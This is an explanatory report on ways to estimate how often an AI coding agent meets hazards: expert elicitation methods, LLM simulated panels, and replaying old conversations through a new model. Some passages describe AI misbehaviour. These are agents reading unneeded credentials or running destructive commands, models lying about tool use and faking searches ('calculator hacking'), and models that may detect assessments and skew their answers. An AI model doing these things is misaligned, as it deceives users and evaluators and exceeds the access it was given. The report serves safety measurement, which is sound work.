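The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows the group all four curves and asks why they differ. Ruth and Hana discover that each of them has half of the calculation. Owen explains that his narrow range is based on one busy week on his team. Mei has seen customers paste keys into support tickets, which nobody else had considered.

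The facilitator asks the group what a rational impartial observer, known as RIO, would believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing their arguments. SHELF does not require the experts to hold the same beliefs themselves, which four people will rarely do after an afternoon's discussion. RIO would give more weight to whoever had argued better, without siding entirely with anyone. O'Hagan reports that his groups have always agreed on RIO's distribution. If a group does split, EFSA advises fitting a separate distribution for each faction.

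Coder 2's panel settles on quartiles of 5, 12 and 30 per 1,000 tasks. It follows EFSA's version of the method, which uses quartiles in both rounds. O'Hagan now prefers a different kind of question for the group round, such as how probable it is that the rate exceeds 20 per 1,000, because experts asked for a second median tend to bargain over their first ones.

The facilitator also needs to spot groupthink, a false agreement that makes the distribution too narrow. EFSA suggests privately calculating an equal-weight pool of the experts' first distributions as a benchmark. Here the pool has quartiles of about 5, 14 and 25, so the group's distribution is slightly wider and shows no sign of groupthink. If the group had agreed on quartiles of 10, 12 and 15, the facilitator would have needed to ask what argument removed so much uncertainty. The pool's median is close to the group's only because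 Owen and Mei happened to guess high, and the pool still does not combine Ruth's evidence with Hana's.

O'Hagan sees RIO as an advantage over mathematical pooling because a SHELF distribution at least represents an imaginary person's beliefs, whereas a pooled one represents nobody's. This advantage seems modest, because the developer needs a distribution that matches Coder 2's logs, and representing an imaginary person's beliefs does not make a match more likely. The two methods are also similar in that neither requires the experts to believe the final distribution. As EFSA explains Cooke's position, experts using his pooling method agree in advance to accept its result as the group's answer, without having to believe it themselves. RIO is more useful for letting experts stop defending their first number.

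### Reading the tail back

The group has given three numbers, and the developer needs a whole distribution. A lognormal curve, under which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution, suits a rate that cannot be negative and might be very high. With the median at 12, the calculation is short:

σ = (ln 30 − ln 5) / (2 × 0.6745) = 1.33

mean = 12 × exp(σ² / 2) ≈ 29

95th percentile = 12 × exp(1.645 × σ) ≈ 107

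Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 0.6745 is the distance from the median to the upper quartile of a standard normal distribution. The mean is more than twice the median and almost equal to the upper quartile. The distribution gives about an 11% chance that the rate exceeds 60, the value assumed for hazard A in the earlier example of expected harm.

The lognormal's 95th percentile of 107 comes from the shape of the curve, and nobody in the group mentioned it. A gamma distribution, which SHELF's software also offers, is another reasonable choice. Its quartiles (about 5, 13 and 29) are so close to the lognormal's that the group's three numbers give little basis for choosing between the two curves. But the gamma's 95th percentile is near 68 and its mean is near 21, while the lognormal's mean is almost 40% higher.

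The difference comes from the upper tail. Under the lognormal, rates above 107 have only a 5% chance but contribute 38% of the mean, which is used to calculate expected harm. A small error in the tail would hardly move the mean of a symmetrical quantity such as a person's height, but the tail of a skewed rate can affect the mean more than anything the experts discussed.

The facilitator therefore reads the tail back in plain terms: "This curve gives a one in twenty chance that Coder 2 will read an unneeded credential in more than 107 of every 1,000 tasks, or more than one in ten. Would RIO believe that?" Mei might say yes, because a few large customers keep keys in almost every project. If the group thinks one task in ten is absurd, it can choose the gamma curve or lower its upper quartile, and the facilitator records why.

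O'Hagan describes a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The first curve was symmetrical, so they rejected it as a poor match for their asymmetrical beliefs. The next was a lognormal curve that started at −2%, and the facilitator pointed out that it ruled out any larger fall before they accepted it.

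If the experts doubt the tail of the fitted curve, the facilitator should ask them about the tail directly. In EFSA's invented example about bacteria in food, the experts felt that the curve understated the risk of high contamination, so they raised their median from 275 to 330. This raised the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded only slightly, from 2,180 to 2,330. Asking about that level would have been simpler, though the answer would still have been rough, because the taxi experiment suggests that people judge tails badly. Feedback on the fitted curve can expose a tail that nobody believes, but the group cannot use it to decide whether 107 is better than 90.

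### Two rates that may be high together

Credentials and destructive access often have the same cause, a user who runs the agent in an environment connected to live systems. The experts can estimate how often both hazards occur in one task as they would any other target question. A separate question is whether hazard B's overall rate is likely to be high if hazard A's is. Each rate has only one true value, so the experts can't settle this by plotting repeated observations. O'Hagan explains that two rates are independent for an expert if learning one would not change her beliefs about the other; few people would say this is true of A and B.

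SHELF's simplest tool for this is a concordance probability, the probability that both rates lie above their medians or both lie below. A value of 50% corresponds to no correlation. Suppose the group says 70%. A Gaussian copula, which links two distributions without changing either, converts this into a correlation:

correlation = sin(π × (0.70 − 0.50)) ≈ 0.59

The chance that both rates exceed their 95th percentiles is then about 1.5%, six times the 0.25% it would be if the rates were independent. The expected total harm from the two hazards is the same, because means add even when the rates are related. But a developer that assumes independence will underestimate the chance of a very bad outcome on both.

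Version 4 of SHELF added a template for the extension method, in which experts judge one quantity conditional on another. For example, the group could give one median for hazard B if hazard A's rate is 5, and another if it is 30. These judgements are hard, and O'Hagan notes that there is almost no research on which forms of the question people answer well.

He also describes a way to avoid such questions, called elaboration, in which the analyst replaces the related quantities with others that the experts consider independent. For Coder 2, an obvious choice is the share of tasks connected to live systems. Suppose the agent meets hazard A in 80 of every 1,000 connected tasks and 5 of every 1,000 others, and hazard B in 60 and 3. If 10% of tasks are connected, the overall rates per 1,000 tasks are 12.5 for A and 8.7 for B. If 30% are connected, they rise to 27.5 and 20.1. Both rates depend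 on the same uncertain share, so they are correlated without the experts having to judge the correlation themselves. Elaboration can also reduce the experts' work. In the illness study, the number of cases in 2035 was the product of three quantities, and the project already had good data for two of them.

Full elicitation becomes impractical when there are many hazards. O'Hagan considers a joint distribution unreliable if it is fitted to more than four or five dependent quantities. EFSA recommends starting with a quick best guess and likely range for every quantity, then varying each one in the risk model, and holding the workshop only for those that change the result.

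### Whether discussion improves the estimate

EFSA compares SHELF with Cooke's model and Delphi.

| | SHELF | Cooke's model | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Face-to-face discussion | Training and briefing only | Anonymous feedback between rounds |
| Final distribution | Agreed by the group | Weighted by performance | Equal weights |
| Seed questions | None | At least ten per discipline | None |
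| Evidence of accuracy in 2014 | None published | Tests on seed questions | Studies of single estimates, not distributions |

This comparison found no published evidence on how well SHELF performs. The finding is more credible because O'Hagan and Oakley, whose method it is, both belonged to the working group that prepared the comparison. EFSA recommended none of the three methods over the others, and its courses still taught all three when Sahlin et al. (2024) reported on them in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*.

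Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* as the first direct comparison of the two methods. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions alone and then again as a SHELF group. For each question, the classical model weighted the specialists by their answers to the other nine. The logarithmic and quadratic scores in the table both reward a distribution for placing high probability density on the true answer.

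| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two of the three scores, but the design favoured it. In the group round, the experts answered every question a second time, with a facilitator present to explain the wording, and Williams and colleagues accept that this may have helped. Nobody tested how much the experts would have improved by reconsidering alone. The squared errors also mix percentages with counts per 100,000 people, so a few questions could dominate the total.

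The classical model's side of the comparison has a problem too. The paper's formulas use the same measure for calibration and informativeness, so a perfectly calibrated expert would receive no weight. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but the study is not a clean test of Cooke's method.

One episode in the study supports O'Hagan's argument better than the scores do. Expert 1's answers differed sharply from the others' on the four questions that asked for counts per 100,000, possibly because the scale was unfamiliar, and moved closer to them after the group talked. Cooke's classical model gave Expert 1 no weight, but without those four questions it would have given Expert 1 the largest weight of the three experts, 0.45. Discussion can uncover a misunderstanding that scoring would treat as poor judgement. A practice question on the same scale might have uncovered it too, and Cooke's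 method also allows for such training.

SHELF's distributions were usually narrower than the pools, which could reflect shared knowledge or shared overconfidence. Critics of group methods expect overconfidence. A senior or forceful expert can dominate, quieter experts may keep their evidence to themselves, and people who want to agree may hide their doubts. The private round helps because it records what each person thought before anyone spoke. O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member of the panel. That is difficult inside a company, where the people who know most about Coder 2 may report to one another. The developer could recruit some experts from outside, or ask the most senior person to submit evidence in writing and not attend.

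Much then depends on the facilitator. SHELF's website suggests that an untrained person who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation, but O'Hagan writes that the facilitator must have expertise in the process, and his own illness study shows why. The group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts gave reasons for keeping it, but the record contains neither his challenge nor their reasons. He concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the judgement was defensible. SHELF's documentation is supposed to let outsiders check the result, but here it left out the exchange they would most want to check.

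A good facilitator cannot make up for evidence that no one on the panel has. If none of the experts knows that a planned feature will make Coder 2 read chat histories, the group will confidently agree on a distribution that ignores it. The SHELF forms include a step in which experts list gaps in their combined expertise, but this helps only with gaps they can recognise. Pooling has the same weakness, although four experts who have not conferred are less likely to give up a wide range.

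Supporters of Cooke's model can at least point to a score. O'Hagan replies that the score measures performance on seed questions, which differ from the quantities of interest in ways that may matter. Good seed questions are hardest to find for new subjects. Williams and colleagues wanted to ask about a new diagnostic test, but their experts had helped collect all the data on it, so the seed questions had to cover the existing test.

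This criticism of seed questions is fair, but it does not make an unscored group more accurate. The same study shows that a SHELF group can answer seed questions and be scored. The main obstacle is time, because EFSA expects a good group to get through four to six quantities in two days. At that pace, ten seed questions would take Coder 2's panel another three to five days.

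## Delphi and IDEA, in which people or language models revise estimates in rounds

A SHELF workshop keeps its experts together for two days, and everyone can hear who holds which view. If Owen is Mei's manager, she may not tell him that his range is far too narrow. In the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, the experts don't meet and their answers are anonymous. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately sends a facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers, the disagreements and the arguments for unusual answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

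There are strong reasons to work this way. Estimates are anonymous, so nobody can defer to a senior colleague's. The second round also lets panelists share evidence, which they don't do under Cooke's pooling. Ruth and Hana, who each held half of the calculation for hazard A, could read each other's written reasons and both reach 12 per 1,000 tasks without meeting. Because everyone works remotely, the panel can be far larger than a group that has to hold a conversation, and can include people who would never give up two days to meet.

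The method is slow, though. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and Coder 2 is a few weeks from release. An expert who doesn't understand another expert's reasons has to wait a round to ask about them. She can also see how far her estimate is from the group's, and may move towards the group only because hers is an outlier. When the estimates settle, the facilitator can't tell from the numbers whether the experts learned something or gave in to the group.

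### IDEA and its four-step question

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer protocol that keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) sets out the steps. A varied group of experts, often five to nine people, first clarifies what the questions mean, and each expert privately gives an estimate with a range. The experts then compare their answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to test each other's evidence and find where they have read the question differently. Each expert then privately gives a second, final estimate, and the analyst averages these, usually with equal weights.

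IDEA has one discussion and one revision, and the group does not have to agree. An expert who remains unpersuaded keeps her estimate, which counts equally in the average. In SHELF, she would have to argue that it should influence the group's judgement of what a rational impartial observer would believe. IDEA is less anonymous than Delphi because experts can recognise a colleague's argument when she makes it aloud, but they write their final answers in private.

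For each quantity, the expert answers four questions. For hazard B they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of affected tasks per 1,000?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

In Cooke's method, experts give values for fixed probabilities, whereas in the four-step format the expert chooses the values and then says how confident she is in them. This order avoids the problem in O'Hagan's taxi experiment because nobody has to name a 95% bound. Hemming and colleagues report that the four-step format produces less overconfidence than asking for a range at a fixed confidence level.

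One expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%, so the analyst has to rescale them to a common level, usually 90%, before combining them. The simplest rule stretches each side of the range in proportion:

new lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / confidence

new upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / confidence

Suppose Mei's best guess is that Coder 2 will meet hazard B in 15 of every 1,000 tasks, and she is 70% confident that the number is between 4 and 60. The proportional rule multiplies the distance from her best guess to each bound by 90/70, or about 1.29.

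| Mei's range for hazard B, per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Lower end | Best guess | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she gave it, at 70% | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Rescaled to 90% in proportion | 0.9 | 15 | 73 |
| Rescaled to 90% on a logarithmic scale, with a normal curve | 1.8 | 15 | 135 |

The proportional rule is exact only if Mei spreads her probability evenly over the range and just beyond it. Most people give less probability to more extreme values, so the range has to widen further to take in the extra 20%. For a normal curve the factor is 1.59. The last row applies that factor to the logarithm of the rate, which also suits a quantity that might be several times higher than the best guess. This raises the upper end from 73 to 135, although Mei's answers are the same. If Mei had claimed 60% confidence, the proportional rule would also have put her lower end at −1.5 tasks, which is impossible.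 The logarithmic rule fails for anyone who claims 100% confidence, because no finite range holds all of a normal curve.

The developer should choose the rule before the first round and show each expert her rescaled range before the second. Mei may well think 135 is absurd, and she can then say so.

### An aircraft that Australia had never flown

The best test of IDEA for a problem like Coder 2's comes from the Australian Department of Defence. In 2017 it wanted to forecast in-service losses of a proposed new aircraft, which Hemming and colleagues call the Skua. Australia had never flown the Skua, so the department took loss records from elsewhere and asked experts to adjust them. Each question described a foreign air force with a fleet the same size as Australia's that loses a given number of Skuas to one cause, such as inexperienced crews. The experts estimated how many Australia would lose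 to that cause, all else being equal.

Coder 2's developer is in nearly the same position. It has Coder 1's counts and knows some of what has changed. It could ask an expert: "Coder 1 met hazard B in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. If the only difference were that Coder 2 can work for hours without supervision, what would the number be?" (The 10 is invented.) The question is easy to answer, but it gives the expert the old rate before she has thought of one herself.

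The defence panel answered 32 questions, of which 17 were targets and 15 were calibration questions (Hemming and colleagues' term for seed questions). The experts gave their first estimates in a spreadsheet sent by email, then discussed and revised them in a two-day workshop. A developer with thirty hazards could use IDEA for all of them, whereas SHELF would take weeks at its pace of four to six quantities in two days.

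The average expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer only 36% of the time, even though the questions used the four-step format. Combining the experts' estimates with equal weights substantially improved calibration, and so did having the experts discuss their estimates and then estimate again. Both steps also raised the score used in Cooke's classical model. Weighting the experts by performance then made the combined estimates more precise and informative, as in Cooke's own database, where the weights mainly narrowed the distributions.

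These results are good evidence against relying on one trusted engineer, but weaker evidence that discussion improves estimates, because the experts also had more time to think before their second answers. All but two of the calibration questions were about past events that staff had found on public websites and in papers, so an expert might have already seen some of the answers.

Secrecy caused a more practical problem. The university researchers who knew the protocols could not review the questions until they had security clearance. By then the department had sent out ten calibration questions that asked for ratios, but the target questions asked for numbers of aircraft. The team had to send five more in the right form. A company that brings in outside help for an unreleased agent could easily make the same mistake, so it should get the confidentiality agreements signed before anyone drafts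 a question.

### The nearest studies of AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest Delphi study of AI risk, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread their probabilities across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

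That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. Doubling the panel would narrow it even if every expert were wrong in the same direction. The researchers caution that the values summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The web summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless says that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most risk frameworks. That comparison is valid only if the estimate is roughly right, which agreement among 272 people cannot establish.

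A bad question is also hard to fix in a large remote panel. In the survey, experts had to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems by adapting a scale written for human and civil rights. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgement of the risk.

To ask about encounter rates, a study of this kind would need to replace its severity levels with counts per 1,000 tasks and define each event precisely enough to find it in a log. It would also need a different panel, because few of the 272 panelists would know how Coder 2's customers set up their databases, and a company is unlikely to send an unreleased product's design to that many outsiders. Remote work makes a large panel possible, but a few well-informed people would probably be more useful here.

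*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA on a much narrower question, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and assumed for each one that it was the hardest the model could solve. They also received a starting figure of 25%, the estimated probability of success without a language model. The online workshop took two hours, with fifteen minutes per task, including five for discussion.

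The experts put the probability at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model able to solve all of Cybench. Eleven of the twenty experts invited accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through. Murray and colleagues excluded another two for misreading the question. The estimates for the later tasks therefore come from only five people, in two groups that did not hear each other.

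The published table of answers shows what the discussion did. On the fourth task, a Python puzzle that took the fastest human team 244 minutes, the estimates moved like this:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 34% | 33% |

Estimates within each group converged, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A had reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. Group B had reasoned that puzzles are tidier than real malware work. If the study had run only Group A, its final answers would have looked like near-consensus on a figure far above Group B's. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance in who was in which group. Still, a developer using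 IDEA should run two separate groups if it can find the experts, because close agreement within one group is weak evidence of what another would conclude.

In the same table, one expert lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The expert may have corrected a misunderstanding or given in to the group, but left no written reason, so nobody can now tell which. A company should require a sentence of explanation for every large revision.

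To use this design, Coder 2's developer would have to replace the puzzles, because they measure what a model can do, whereas an encounter rate depends mostly on where users run the agent and what they let it access. The experts would need a description of Coder 2's planned features, default permissions and customers. The developer should also shuffle the questions, because some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each harder task.

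The same research programme then studied a whole attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and ran a human panel on one of them, ransomware aimed at small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten uncertain quantities, including how many criminal groups would attempt the attack, how often, and how much a victim would pay. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI capability, so each person made 50 estimates. They answered the four-step question for each estimate and gave written reasons, then repeated the whole set after a workshop.

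The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1. An encounter rate per 1,000 tasks also has a maximum, but that doesn't limit relative disagreement about a rare hazard. One expert could estimate 2 and another 60, which are both close to zero on a scale of 1,000 but differ by a factor of 30. Coder 2's panel should therefore expect the wider disagreement seen for quantities.

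Some answers also suggested inattention. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, although the question was about how much AI would add to it. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others gave narrow ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Coder 2's developer could make the task lighter, because it has one agent and does not need five capability levels. Ten hazards would take ten estimates per round instead of 50.

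### Many narrow questions or one broad one

The 50 estimates are inputs to a calculation. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. One objection made online is that the experts might do at least as well if somebody described the AI model to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. A person answering that broad question can allow for things the formula omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and victims improving their defences after losing money. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they presumably disagree with the formula, which the organisers have hidden by never asking about it.

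The developers of the ransomware model reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. When a question is broad, each expert may imagine a different situation, so the answers differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Narrow questions also show where experts disagree and which part of the risk is worth reducing. The developers cite older research that supports breaking quantities down, but concede that they do not know whether the benefit remains after the separate estimates are recombined. They would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the results.

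A calculation for hazard B shows what the dispute turns on. The broad question asks for the number of affected tasks per 1,000. The narrow version multiplies the share of tasks connected to valuable data, the share of those in which Coder 2 submits a deleting or overwriting command, and the share of those in which it could not restore the data. Suppose that an expert's estimate of each share is typically off by a factor of 2, and that her direct estimate of the rate is typically off by a factor of 4. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of

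exp(√3 × ln 2) ≈ 3.3

which is better than the direct estimate. If all three errors go the same way, because she thinks users are more careful than they are, the product is off by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which is twice as bad.

Errors about one population of users probably do tend to go in the same direction, so the objection is a serious one here. The formula could also miss a connection between its parts. For example, users who find Coder 2 good at database work will give it access to more databases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar doubts from participants in a 2026 workshop on risk modelling, who warned that a detailed model can look more accurate than it is when data are sparse.

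For Coder 2, asking both kinds of question takes almost no extra effort. The expert should answer the broad question first, so that her own multiplication does not anchor her answer. If she says 40 per 1,000 and her shares multiply to 9 per 1,000, the facilitator can ask what the shares leave out. After release, the company can count the total and each of the three shares in Coder 2's logs to see which approach came closer. The ransomware model has no comparable record to check against.

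### Language models as the panel

Nine human experts spent weeks or months on the ransomware estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 in eleven minutes for about $11. Their method gives one language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asks each for its own estimate and written reasons. Another instance of the model acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary, and the five personas then revise their estimates.

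Nobody knows the true values in a ransomware model, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on numbers they could check. They took published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one rate at a time and had the panel estimate it from the rest. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between estimates and true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

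These correlations are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about estimating encounter rates than they might seem. The panel answered in a single round, so the correlations do not test revision. On one benchmark, part of the correlation comes from the difference between easy and hard types of task, and within a single type it averages 0.71. The panel also depended heavily on knowing which agents it was rating. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. A language model's training data includes a great deal about well-known agents but will include nothing about Coder 2. The panel's stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so the simulated experts have much the same trouble with ranges as human experts.

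In the repeated ransomware study, the language models' probability estimates stayed close to the human medians. How close their count estimates were depended on the model. The table gives the final medians for an AI at the highest capability level.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

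Murray and colleagues had run their own simulated panel on the ransomware model, with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single round. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its counts were as much as 70% lower, and its estimate of the total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. The human estimates may be wrong too. But if one model gives 27 attackers and another gives 175 from the same briefing, a developer who consulted only one of them would not know how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

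The personas don't solve this. Different personas of the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Five personas of one model are more like one expert answering five times than like a panel. Comparing models from different developers is more useful, and their first-round answers are the best ones to compare.

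One of the ransomware questions also gives a clear example of a second round making an estimate worse. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, and the human experts read it that way. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The one Opus 4.1 persona that used the intended figure started at $575,000 for the least capable AI, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably included the chance of payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

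They could find the cause because they had the models' reasoning, and they could fix it because running the panel again was cheap. Researchers can rarely rerun a human panel. A developer could test its questions on a simulated panel of language models before any expert sees them, and the models' estimates wouldn't need to be accurate for this purpose.

Letting language models supply the estimates themselves is more controversial. At the risk-modelling workshop, some participants worried that the approach was new and had little empirical support. Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that it is circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one that poses it. They add that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in an assessment and bias their answers. However, human experts are expensive and scarce. Workshop participants said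 that very few people understand both a specialist field and how AI is developing, and the fact that 34 experts did not join the ransomware panel suggests that even people who understand only one of the two are hard to recruit. Jackson and colleagues do not rule out simulated experts, but call for validating them and combining them with human oversight.

For encounter rates, deliberate bias seems less worrying than shared blind spots, because the company will be able to detect a badly wrong estimate from Coder 2's logs within 90 days of release. If the panel runs on a close relative of Coder 2, both will have been trained on much the same data. The panel could then fail to count a kind of workplace that is rare in that data, and the agent could make mistakes in that same kind of workplace. The company would then train the agent too little on the hazard that needed it most.

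Using an unrelated model reduces this problem but might mean sending Coder 2's design documents to a competitor. The company could avoid that by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial ones in Lorenz and Fritz's tests, but both came out after the benchmarks, so their training data may have included the answers. Coder 1's logs are private and can't have been in either model's training data. With ten seed questions drawn from those logs, the company could test in an afternoon whether a simulated panel is accurate enough to use alongside Ruth, Hana, Owen and Mei.

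## Measuring on the previous agent's traffic instead of asking experts

Coder 2's developer can count how often Coder 1 met hazard B without asking experts. Suppose it draws 20,000 of Coder 1's tasks at random and finds the hazard in 200 of them. The rate is then 10 per 1,000 tasks, with a 90% interval from about 8.8 to 11.2. The expert panel's performance-weighted range for Coder 2 was 2 to 140.

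The two ranges describe different agents, but the contrast is still a serious argument against elicitation. Much of what Ruth, Hana and Mei know about users comes from the same activity that the logs record, and they remember it selectively. Experts' ranges are also often too narrow, as they were in the Australian defence study. A second analyst can also repeat a count exactly. After release, the developer can run the same detector on Coder 2's traffic, so a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from two people reading a definition differently. A company could check an elicited distribution against its logs too, but none seems to have published one.

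The obvious weakness is that Coder 2 may act differently from Coder 1 in the same situation. OpenAI's deployment simulation deals with this by putting the new model into the old model's situations before release.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI published the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it mainly on ChatGPT. (They are not the Williams and colleagues who compared SHELF with Cooke's model.) The method has five steps:

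1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives a prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and freeze that rate as the forecast.
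5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast is therefore an average over the old model's contexts:

forecast = sum over contexts of (share of old traffic) × (chance that the new model misbehaves there)

The real rate after release follows the same formula, but with shares of the new traffic. If users bring the new model the same mix of situations, and the simulation is realistic, the two rates should agree.

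Such a rate counts failures across all traffic, so it combines the encounter rate with the failure rate per encounter. None of the categories OpenAI tracked is an encounter with a hazard. But Coder 2's developer could write a grader that flags any response in which the agent reads a credential it doesn't need, whether or not the agent misuses it.

Replayed conversations also look real to the model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, and a credential planted in an artificial workspace is easy to identify as part of a test.

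### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories, such as hateful content and false claims about tool use. They filed forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation after it and filed new ones before looking at the outcomes. The main results come from this second set, so they are blind but not pre-release forecasts. The forecasts for the earlier models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

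Simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Over the three releases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test sets, called Challenging Prompts, which consist of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, did so in seven (54%).

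The published results for each category make that gap slightly less impressive. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test couldn't show a rise or a fall. Without those three cases, simulation scores nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten. Still, a test that can't detect a change in extremism is a real problem for a developer, and simulation did detect it.

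Predicting the rates themselves is harder. The table shows five of the 20 categories.

| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

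The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Few expert panels would have predicted that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled.

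To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Here both the model and the contexts are right, so any remaining gap must come from an unrealistic environment (apart from sampling noise). The total error then splits into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on new prefixes) × (simulated rate on new prefixes / forecast)

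The left-hand factor measures the effect of the environment, and the right-hand factor measures the effect of the change in prefixes. The environment caused most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated simulated responses with different software than the one that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

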